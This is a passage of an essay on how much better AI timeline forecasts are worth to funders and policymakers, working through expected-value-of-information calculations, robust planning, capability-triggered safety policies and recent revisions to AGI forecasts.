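The 20% and 35% gains compare a funder who is certain and wrong with one who is certain and right. They don't measure what research is worth to an uncertain funder, who may already be on the right schedule. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about which model is true averages over the chances that the funder's schedule is right or wrong. Cook's post doesn't calculate the EVPI, but it can be calculated from the post's four utilities.

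A funder with a 50% credence in A that could learn which model is true before choosing a schedule would have an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.1925. Without learning this, it would expect 0.170 from A's schedule and 0.175 from B's. Learning which model is true would therefore gain it 0.0175, or 10%, over B's schedule. This is the most it could gain, because a schedule designed for the even mixture would do at least as well as B's.

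At 90% credence in A, the funder expects 0.2089 if it learns the truth and 0.2044 if it follows A's schedule without learning it, so it can gain at most 0.0045, or about 2%, from better information. Switching schedules would gain it 35% if B is true, but it gives B only a 10% chance.

| Credence in A | Most to gain, spending model | Most to gain, capacity model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0035 (2%) | 0.0021 (1%) |
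| 25% | 0.0088 (5%) | 0.0053 (3%) |
| 50% | 0.0175 (10%) | 0.0105 (6%) |
| 75% | 0.0113 (6%) | 0.0158 (11%) |
| 90% | 0.0045 (2%) | 0.0069 (5%) |

The capacity model has the larger headline gain but the smaller ceiling at 50% credence, because B's schedule is the better choice there and already avoids the 45% mistake. The ceilings peak where the two pure schedules do equally well, at a credence of about 56% in the spending model and 77% in the capacity model. Neither peak is above 12%.

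The better a compromise schedule works, the further the true gain falls below the ceiling. Cook notes that in the spending model, a small rise in the credence in A can push spending much earlier. If the best schedule jumps from something like B's to something like A's as the credence in A rises, compromises don't help much and the true gain is close to the ceiling. The gain is smaller if the best schedule shifts gradually.

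If the funder initially gives each model a 50% chance and can choose only between the two pure schedules, a study that picks the true model 80% of the time would raise expected utility from 0.175 to 0.1845, or about 5%.

The gain is larger for an overconfident funder. A funder that is certain of A when the evidence supports only 50% confidence will follow A's schedule. Given the evidence, that schedule is worth 0.170, so learning the truth would add 0.0225, or 13%. Cook therefore thinks timelines work is worth most to people who are already highly confident in short timelines, particularly if they are giving up capacity growth in order to crunch now.

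All these ceilings are modest compared with what a funder could gain by using existing forecasts to spend at a sensible rate. Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule with one that spends 4% of the fund every year, which was already more than they thought the movement was spending. At medium difficulty, the best schedule was about 39% better if the median was 2030 and 15% better if it was 2040.

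### Time spent thinking about the date

Working out a view on timelines also takes time away from other work. In an appendix, Cook considers a person who spends a while deliberating, without producing new research, and then works on a better schedule until AGI arrives. The person won't regret deliberating if the improvement over the remaining years outweighs the work they missed. Cook calls this toy model "highly flawed", and it does ignore that people can think about timelines alongside other work.

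If a person has *L* years left, and the update raises their yearly output from *u* to *u′*, deliberation is worthwhile when it takes less than *L*(1 − *u/u′*) years. According to Cook, the capacity model suits individuals better, and its utilities can stand in for yearly output. For someone who moved from certainty in B to certainty in A, it would be worth spending up to about 16% of their remaining time on the question, or seven to eight months of the four years between the start of 2023 and A's median. For someone who moved the other way, the limit would be about 32% of 16 years, or five years. Cook hides results above two years because the model doesn't adjust the time remaining for the years spent thinking. The asymmetry still holds, though, because someone who learns they have longer than they thought has more years in which to benefit.

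However, nobody knows beforehand which way they will move. Cook gives the example of a person with a 60% credence in A who expects that, after thinking it over, they will stay at 60% with probability 1/4, fall to 20% with probability 1/4 and rise to 80% with probability 1/2. Their expected credence is still 60%, as it must be. If they can choose only between the two pure schedules, they start on B's and would switch to A's only after rising to 80%. The expected gain is then 1%, which would justify less than a month of deliberation in seven years.

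### Why an exact date would be worth more

If the funder learns that A is true, there is still a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2030, and if it learns that B is true, the possible dates still span decades. Knowing the exact date would let the funder plan its spending to finish just in time. Cook's follow-up doesn't calculate the value of knowing the date, but the earlier model includes a similar case, a "fire alarm" from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive.

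With an alarm six months ahead, the funder spends 10% of its remaining money in those months and gets 36% more utility than it would with no alarm. With a year's warning, it spends 20% and gets 56% more. These gains are several times the 10% ceiling, even though the funder learns the date very late and can spend only a small part of its money in response. Cook and Corlouer find these gains even though they assume that money buys less in the final months than it did before.

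But the fire-alarm figures contain an error. Phil Trammell, whose models of patient giving Cook and Corlouer cite, found that the value of spending after the alarm depended on the unit in which money was counted. The model raises spending to a power below 1 and uses a smaller power after the alarm to represent worse returns. The smaller power lowers the result only if the spending figure is above 1. A sum of 50 million is 50 when counted in millions but 0.05 when counted in billions, and in billions the smaller power raises the result. Cook replied that counting in millions probably avoided the reversal, and that the main results assumed no spending after an alarm. He later called the implementation "subtly problematic" and said he hadn't recomputed the results. The 36% and 56% are therefore weak evidence for the size of the gain, though a funder who knew the exact date could hardly do worse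 than one who knew only which model was true.

### One funder and forty guesses

The four utilities depend on about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Some of his 90% intervals are very wide, such as $1 billion to $15 billion for the money available for AI risk, which he set at $4 billion. He based the $4 billion on a total of $32.3 billion in the whole movement, of which $17 billion was the estimated wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, between Cook's two posts.

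The return on savings is just as uncertain. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, a post from May 2026, assumed 5% a year after inflation. One commenter thought that funds specialising in AI might reasonably return 50–100% a year, and the author replied that strong recent returns are a poor guide to future ones. Cook's 90% interval for the current rate was 5–40%. Saving would be far more attractive at the commenter's figure than anywhere in that range.

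*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* gives a simpler rule for donors, based on giving the same amount each year until AI makes money irrelevant. A donor who thinks five and ten years are equally likely gives 15% of the starting fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a median of seven years, the donor gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The rule doesn't measure how much good the money does, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a better forecast. The post lists investment returns and mixtures of several timelines among the extensions it leaves out.

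*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a rival model, also makes the convenient assumption that there is a single funder. Cook said he began with funding to prevent AI from causing extreme suffering, where there is pretty much one large funder. He conceded that the assumption fits existential risk less well, but thought it worked well enough because the community shares a goal.

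The assumption matters a lot for the value of information, because a small donor can't set the community's schedule and can only push total spending up or down. Cook thought the community was spending much less than even model B recommended. In that case a donor should push for more spending whichever model is true, and learning which one is true wouldn't change the decision. This may still be the case. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that money for AI safety isn't moving fast enough, and that a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it can't buy in 2028, because politicians are settling their positions on AI now. Cook added, though, that because the rest of the community spends so little, a donor who becomes convinced of short timelines will find better uses for extra money than the model implies, so the gain from that update is probably larger than the model's estimate.

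The model also assumes that spending can't change the date. Cook and Corlouer expected that any delay funders could cause would be too small to matter, at least on short timelines. Governments and AI companies can change the date much more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power among safety research, research on better AI and customers while AI is speeding up its own development. In its reference scenario, that period lasts 18 months, and halving the research on better AI extends it by 4.1 months. A decision-maker with that much control needs to know how each policy would change the date, which neither A nor B describes.

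The two forecasts are from 2022. Cook hoped to write a follow-up with Trammell's corrections, a smaller budget and shorter Metaculus timelines, but none seems to have appeared. The dates in A and B are now outdated, but the contrast between them is less so. Their medians were about 4 and 16 years away when Cook wrote, and Kokotajlo's and Ord's are now about 4 and 12 years away. A rerun with those two might find somewhat less to gain, since the forecasts are closer together, but the change in the budget could easily have a bigger effect.

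Cook expected the gains to be smaller in a version of the model that allows for uncertainty about the inputs as well as the date. When he simulated the earlier model with ranges for nearly every input, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% of the fund a year.

### Turning the gain into money

A 10% rise in utility is hard to compare with a research budget, because converting it to dollars requires a value for a good outcome, and published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoided this problem for global catastrophic risks, meaning threats to civilisation such as nuclear war and large asteroid strikes. He asked how much a funder could pay for research and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as it would without the research.

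Suppose the best option before the research costs *c* and reduces risk by *r*, and the best option afterwards costs *c′* and reduces risk by *r′*. The research is worth *c* × *r′/r* − *c′*, averaged over its possible findings. Seth Baum, Barrett's colleague at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives a simple example. If research shows that a $20 million project reduces risk as much as a $25 million one, the research is worth $5 million, even if it cost much less.

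Barrett's example compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, at $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone on Earth, at $1.8 trillion. If the example includes nuclear war, which the food would also help people survive, storing food has an 80% chance of being the better buy, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. If it leaves out nuclear war, tracking and deflecting asteroids has a 99.9% chance of being the better buy, yet perfect information is still worth $400 million. On Raiffa and Schlaifer's definition, that information would probably be worth very little, because it would almost never change the choice. Barrett's formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same, so his figures aren't strictly expected values of perfect information. He also holds each risk constant over time, so his model can't account for an arrival date.

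His basic idea still works for Cook's funder, because we can ask how much extra money would raise utility by as much as learning the truth would. Cook and Corlouer found that 10% more money raises utility by 4.7% and 50% more raises it by about 22%. On those figures, the 10% ceiling at even credence equals the gain from about 22% more money, or roughly $900 million on a $4 billion fund. The 2% ceiling at 90% credence equals the gain from a little under $200 million. Both sums are upper limits, and they are rough because the earlier model's results used different timelines. A smaller fund would give smaller sums.

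Estimates of the value of climate research are far larger. Chris Hope of Cambridge studied the transient climate response, which is the warming after 70 years in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. He found that halving the range of uncertainty about it would be worth $10.3 trillion if the answer came in time to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion, about 6% less, if it came in time for 2030 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *The value of climate change research*, 2015). Hope measured the gain from re-optimising emissions across the whole world economy, while Cook's funder controls a few billion dollars. Cook's figures therefore leave out whatever governments and companies might gain from the same forecast.

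Hope acknowledged that the trillions depend on governments changing their emissions once they learn the answer. Late answers can keep much of their value if decision-makers act on them. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* estimated that, under a 2°C target, learning gradually would save $3.31 trillion a year in 2005 dollars, compared with $5.87 trillion for full information from the start. Full information was worth about 4.5 times as much under a 2°C target as under a 2.5°C target.

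Such estimates have influenced real purchases. Another study by Hope valued better information about a component of climate sensitivity at about $590 billion worldwide, and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, included that estimate in the business case for a £97 million supercomputer. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge academic helps to improve climate modelling* puts the average benefit to Britain from getting that information sooner at just under £1 billion. The business case needed only the benefit of getting the information sooner, a small fraction of the information's full value.

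## Do plans that work on any timeline make precise forecasts unnecessary?

In the calculations so far, the decision-maker has to choose between plans that suit different dates. Some people who work on AI policy think this choice rarely comes up. They favour robust strategies, meaning plans that do acceptably well whether powerful AI comes early or late, and they conclude that the field should spend less effort on forecasting the date.

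### The case for acting the same way on any date

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, made this argument in 2022 in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*. He agreed that people should act very differently if AGI is one year away than if it is 100 years away, but thought the right actions are mostly the same across a "more reasonable range of possibilities". He thought people should agree on norms for publishing AI research, make risk assessment more rigorous, help AI companies share safety methods, bring capable and well-meaning people into companies and governments, start serious regulation, and do basic research on safety and policy.

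Brundage thought all of this needed to happen as fast as possible on any timeline, and that much of it also helped with present systems. For example, a company that assesses today's models carefully gets practice it will need for the next generation. He thought the date had become less important for raising awareness too, because existing systems were alarming enough to persuade most undecided people. Campaigners no longer needed to discuss the details of AGI. In about a decade of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases where a more confident view of the date would have helped much.

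Elmore made a blunter version of this argument in April 2025. She thinks people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high, and that a pause makes sense whatever level AI has reached since GPT-4. She thinks an intervention is probably too fragile to work on if every small update to a forecast affects whether it is worth doing. She had seen people give up projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. In her view, they were treating the median date as a deadline after which their work would have no value. But a project can do good in every year before AI arrives, and AI may well arrive after the median.

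Several people who replied to her agreed with part of this. Todd said people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month, and tlevin said people plan too much around a median year. Another commenter argued that no amount of forecasting will make anyone confident about how AI will go, so people need a plan that still works if their forecast is wrong. The commenter suggested an international treaty that slows all developers at once.

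### A plan that does well on both dates

A robust plan can be the best choice on present evidence, but someone who has one may still have use for a better forecast. To see how, suppose the foundation in the two-plan example finds a third plan that scores 8 whether AI comes early or late.

| | AI comes early (0.3) | AI comes late (0.7) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
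| Build first | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Robust plan | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Best plan, date known | 10 | 9 | 9.3 |

The robust plan has the highest expected score even though it isn't the best plan for either date, so the foundation should adopt it without waiting for more evidence. The expected value of perfect information falls from 2.4 to 1.3 (9.3 − 8). It stays above zero because the robust plan scores 2 points less than the best plan if AI comes early and 1 point less if it comes late.

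The robust plan also suits people with very different forecasts. "Build first" beats it only if the chance of early AI is below about 14%, and "act now" beats it only if the chance is above about 67%. Ord's 20% and Kokotajlo's roughly 50% both fall in between, so they could disagree about the date and still fund the same work, which is Brundage's point.

The robust plan reduces the value of the study that is right 80% of the time from 1.22 to 0.20. An "early" finding raises the chance of early AI to 63%, just short of the two-thirds the foundation would need to switch from the robust plan. A "late" finding lowers the chance to 10%, and the foundation switches to "build first", which then scores 8.32. Without the robust plan, the "early" finding changed the decision instead.

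A more accurate study keeps more of its value when a robust plan is available. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth 1.81 points without the robust plan and 0.71 with it. To have any value, a study has to be right at least 72% of the time with the robust plan, compared with 59% without it. A good robust plan therefore makes rough research on the date almost worthless, but good research is still worth doing.

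Information about when AI will arrive would be worthless only if one plan were the best whether AI comes early or late, scoring 10 in the first case and 9 in the second. With the same budget, that plan would have to do as well as an emergency programme if AI comes early and as well as a decade of institution-building if it comes late.

A robust plan can also be a poor choice. If the third plan scored 6.5 on either date, no forecast would affect its score, but the foundation should still build first, because that scores 6.9 on average. The 6.5-point plan would be best only if the chance of early AI were between about 36% and 42%. Elmore's advice to drop plans that a new forecast could undermine would sometimes lead people to choose a worse plan. She is more convincing about small updates, which, as with the master's degree, change only those choices where a mistake does little harm.

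Her own proposal may not work equally well on every timeline either. One commenter on her post argued that governments are very unlikely to agree to a pause until many more people are worried about AI, so advocacy now mainly prepares for that moment. Campaigners can make the same demand on any timeline, but their chance of winning a pause depends on how many years they have.

### How much the range of dates matters

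Brundage's claim depends on which dates count as reasonable. His example of a reasonable forecast in 2022 was that AGI would probably arrive this century but probably not in the next few years. He agreed that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is 100 years away, and Ord's 80% interval, from 3 to 100 years, covers nearly all of that range.

Commenters on Brundage's essay had already disagreed about which differences between forecasts matter. One cared whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or more than 10%, because 10% is enough to put alignment near the top of anyone's priorities, but cared much less whether it was one-third or two-thirds. Another asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. Both of those forecasts put the chance by 2050 above 10%, but a median a few months away leaves much less time to train people or pass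 laws than one 24 years away.

Because time and money are limited, the right order for the items on Brundage's list, and the right amount of each, could still depend on the date even if all of them are worth doing on any timeline. One commenter pointed out that people who move into alignment leave other work undone, and that the timeline at least partly determines which regulations add value. *Radical Optionality* makes a strong case for governments to act despite the uncertainty. It argues that if governments accept that a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution may come within years or decades, virtually anything that even slightly improves the odds is worth the cost. This supports a larger budget, but legislators would still have to decide which bills to pass first.

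Another critic doubted that some of the actions were good at all. This commenter guessed that most efforts to place well-meaning people at AI companies had done net harm, and thought regulation could achieve little beyond slowing the field down. Brundage replied that he should have distinguished actions he thinks are good on most timelines from actions that all reasonable observers would support on any timeline. A plan that doesn't depend on the timeline can still depend on other contested assumptions, which a better timeline forecast wouldn't settle.

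By October 2024, Brundage had changed his mind about forecasting. He still described many policy actions as fairly independent of the exact timeline in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, but he now thought that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. He compared this to the warnings about pandemics before COVID. On this view, a forecast has little value to an official who would take the robust action anyway, but it could be very useful to one who would otherwise do nothing.

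It is hard to say how often forecasts persuade such officials. Elmore thinks timelines create panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. tlevin replied that specific dates can help people who vaguely feel that AI is inevitable and nothing can be done. A commenter on Brundage's essay had seen acquaintances become much more worried after reading forecasts than after reading descriptions of the alignment problem, though this is only an anecdote. Brundage acknowledged that forecasting might become very rigorous while policy stayed slow.

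His own advice also came to depend more on timelines. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, written in late 2024, Brundage called it almost certain that companies would build and deploy AI better than humans in nearly every domain within a few years. He urged people who could improve AI governance to do so immediately or within months, rather than plan to have an impact several years later. He also wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. His later post *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* said that the country was well behind and that advocates would have to focus. To choose which goals to drop, advocates need to know roughly how long they have, because some of the laws they might drop would matter only if AI arrives late.

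### Choosing a plan without probabilities

Brundage and Elmore rely on judgment to pick actions that work on any timeline. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a formal method for this called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to results or how likely different possibilities are. Lempert, Popper and Bankes explained the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

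Robust decision making starts with plans, whereas an ordinary analysis settles on a forecast and then looks for the plan that suits it best. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions and search the results for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan to address those failures, often by adding a step to take only if a warning sign appears, and test it again.

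Lempert, Sriver and Keller used this method in 2012 to study whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its terminals against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade. They worked out the conditions under which the investment would pay for itself and then asked whether those conditions were likely enough to justify it. They also ran a conventional probabilistic analysis, which led to similar recommendations. The first method also uses probabilities, but only at the end and to answer a narrower question. Similarly, the foundation with the robust plan doesn't need to know when AI will arrive, only whether the chance of early arrival is below 14%, above two-thirds or somewhere in between.

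A planner can also choose a plan without using probabilities. One rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to pick the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.

| | Regret if AI comes early | Regret if AI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Build first | 8 | 0 | 8 |
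| Robust plan | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rule selects the robust plan, which is also the best choice at a 30% chance of early AI. Without the robust plan, it selects "act now", because the largest regret from "act now" is 5 and the largest from "build first" is 8. It would do so even if the chance of early AI were 1%, where "act now" scores 4.06 on average and "build first" scores 8.93. The foundation would then give up more than half of its expected score to guard against something that almost certainly won't happen.

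Ignoring the probabilities of different timelines makes sense only if the estimates are nearly worthless. Current AI forecasts give wide ranges, but they are more informative than that. A plan chosen to work on any timeline also protects only against the timelines the planner considers. The planner has to decide whether to include AI that arrives next year or AI that takes another century, and forecasting research is one of the few ways to judge that.

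Having more plans to choose from also helps. Lempert and Collins (2007) compared several decision rules in a simple model of a lake that pollution could push past a point of no return. They suggested that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. The foundation that could only act now or build first had no robust strategy. For some funders, designing a third plan may therefore be a better use of money than narrowing the forecast. In the example, the robust plan adds 1.1 points to the expected score, almost as much as the 1.22 points the 80% study adds when that plan isn't available.

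### Planning for the whole distribution

Ord also thinks nobody can pin down the date, but he still uses probabilities. He warns that uncertainty doesn't justify people in assuming whichever credible date they prefer. In his essay for Forethought, he compares this to a mayor hearing that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. He wants planners to take every plausible date into account, including the late ones.

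He recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much and may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that researchers on problems other than alignment almost never explain how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

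Ord expects the world to be very different if transformative AI arrives late. In 2035, for example, the United States will be in its third presidential term from now, other companies may lead the field, AI may run on different core technologies, and unemployment may have reached double digits. Large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote. He therefore advises people to rely less on plans that fit today's politicians and companies, and to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took longer than they expected.

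He also defends projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He once thought it was too late to write another book about AI risk, because a book takes about five years to have an impact. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He forecasts about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within those five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

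Ord's argument about the book needs a forecast, though not a very exact one. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the book would keep only about half its value. If the author could instead do something worth 70% of the book's full value that pays off at once, the book would be the better choice on Ord's forecast but not on Kokotajlo's. If the book's full value were three times that of the alternative, the book would be better on both. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, allowing for AI timelines will change the choice about half the time.

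A funder that spreads its money across many projects also needs probabilities. Suppose it supports two kinds of work, one that helps only if AI comes within five years and one that helps only if AI comes later. Suppose also that each doubling of the money for either kind does the same amount of extra good. The best share for the early kind is then the probability that AI comes within five years, about 20% on Ord's forecast and about 50% on Kokotajlo's. A funder that used 50% when the evidence supported 20% would do as badly as one that divided its money correctly but had 17% less of it. Using 25% instead of 20% would be equivalent to losing less than 1% of its budget.

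On these assumptions, it is worth finding out whether the chance of AI within five years is closer to 20% or 50%, but hardly worth arguing over five percentage points. A commenter on Elmore's post reached a similar view without the arithmetic. They thought the difference between 2 years, 5 years, 20 years and much longer matters for decisions, but finer distinctions often don't. They also thought people should give each of these cases a decent probability.

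The split also depends on what the money is for. Forethought's research note on leverage estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. Within that range, people working directly on the problem have the most leverage near the short end, and funding has the most near the long end. Work to improve the future, assuming there is no takeover, probably has the most leverage if automation takes more than 10 years. A funder with both aims would need at least rough probabilities for each range.

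### Acting on capabilities instead of dates

A planner may be able to avoid forecasting by waiting for events and responding to them, an idea with a long history in technology policy. The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in which governments often act too early, when they know too little, or too late, when the technology is hard to change. He proposed acting in small steps that governments can reverse as they learn more.

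Brundage thinks it is only partly true that better forecasts would let governments know enough while they can still act. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues at OpenAI were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, but he says knowing this didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to study each system, coordinate with other organisations and persuade those who had ignored the forecasts. He also thinks some of the risks were impossible to anticipate. More research on timing would have added little in this case, because the team was already right about it.

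However, governing in small steps works only if each step takes less time than the technology takes to change. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, the excess speed-up in AI coding would double almost five times while a government spent two years on a law. Some steps also can't be reversed. For example, once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that define it), it can't take back the copies.

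AI companies have adopted a version of the step-by-step approach. Anthropic published the first of these policies in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and tests its models for it. It promises to put stated protections in place before going further if a model has the ability. The company doesn't need to know whether that will happen in 2027 or 2037. People who disagree about the date can support the same policy, because most of the burden comes only if the ability appears.

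The policy still needs a forecast of how fast AI is improving, because protections take time to build. Suppose a protection takes Wentworth's 18 months and the dangerous ability doubles every five months. The company would have to start when the ability was about one-twelfth of the dangerous level, or 3.6 doublings short of it. If the ability instead doubled every 3.5 months, it would reach the dangerous level in less than 13 months, and the protection would arrive more than five months late. Starting at one thirty-fifth of the dangerous level would avoid the delay, but the company would pay for the protection much earlier and might never need it.

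So a trigger can replace a forecast of whether something will happen in 2030 or 2040, but not a forecast for the next year or two. Triggers also work badly for measures that take many years, because a government can't train specialists, set up a regulator or negotiate a treaty in the time between two capability levels. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical". A two-year training programme that began after the "High" rating would have been less than a third complete by then.

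Companies can also miss a trigger, because testers may fail to find a dangerous ability if they don't use the right prompts or tools. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Acting on such doubt makes a miss less likely, but it also means the trigger no longer depends only on what the company has measured.

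A company can also change the commitment when acting on the trigger becomes burdensome. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A planner who had relied on the original pledge instead of preparing for early AI would have lost that protection, and would have needed to forecast the company's behaviour as well as its technology.

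One company's thresholds don't bind the others. In an appeal for new policy that cites Astra's capabilities, OpenAI called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. It expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's most advanced systems and become widely available. It also cites its president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the most advanced AI can help defenders. Governments and companies that want to use that window still have to estimate how long it will last.

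## How much can more research narrow the forecasts?

Brundage argued in his 2022 essay that research on AI timelines had already delivered most of its value. Researchers had wanted to reduce uncertainty for decision-makers and to convince outsiders that AGI was a serious possibility. By 2022 they had largely convinced those who could be convinced. Surveys showed that AI researchers considered AGI plausible this century. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took it seriously, and government reports discussed it without dismissing it. Brundage thought slightly more of the same evidence would not persuade the remaining doubters. Forecasters could still raise their confidence, refine definitions and reconcile forecasts that differ because of how the question is worded. He expected less from this work, partly because foreseeing the progress of language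 and image models had helped his own colleagues prepare only a little.

Later evidence supports him on whether AGI is plausible this century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave a similar estimate. But forecasts of the date have changed a lot since 2022.

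### Four years of revisions

In the surveys that Grace and colleagues ran for the research group AI Impacts, the median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two. The Metaculus forecast that Cook used in December 2022 had a median of 2039. In July 2026 the site's users forecast October 2032 for the first general AI system, though that question may not be worded exactly like the one Cook used.

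The forecasters at AI Futures Project have moved their dates both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, because a change in membership alone can move a group's median. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic all moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that published the same tracker, attributed the move to earlier dates to rapid progress at Anthropic. In April 2026 AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

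The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast for such AI, the one Ord reproduced, had a median of 2030.

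| Forecaster and event | Earlier median | Later median | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Metaculus users: general AI | 2039 (December 2022) | 2032 (July 2026) | Several generations of models |
| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Late 2029 (start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Rapid progress at Anthropic |
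| Lifland: Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 (November 2026) | METR's study of Anthropic |

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a shorter record. It began in summer 2025, and the institute first repeated one of its questions in June 2026. The panel's AGI forecasts are much later than AI Futures Project's. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, though, since it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

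The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which can be checked much sooner. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the institute ran the survey in spring 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of nearly seven months, a marked slowdown from the recent four months. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach about six hours. The institute wrote in another report this year that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

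### Did research move the forecasts, or did new models?

Most of the revisions followed new models. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed had seen ChatGPT by 2023, so timelines research probably explains little of the 13-year change in their forecast in one year. Research on existing evidence has moved forecasts less. For its August update, AI Futures Project built two new ways to forecast the Automated Coder, one from the speed-up that programmers get from AI and the other from AI companies' revenue. It considered both a real improvement on extrapolating METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be enough. Yet the dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* barely changed. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing which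 experiments to run, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the forecasting model's scale because of an unpublished evaluation, but this made little difference either.

The November revision is the best argument for more research. Lifland and colleagues name a METR study as the biggest reason for it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

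The AI Futures Project converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which matches a simple calculation, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, and adding that to 1 gives 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

METR's researchers measured progress that had already happened, including progress in models Anthropic had not released, rather than finding a new way to reason about timelines. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on internal models rule out the argument that one model, Claude Mythos, was a jump and that the underlying trend had not changed. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument. Research of this kind moved forecasts by years because the researchers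 had access that other forecasters did not.

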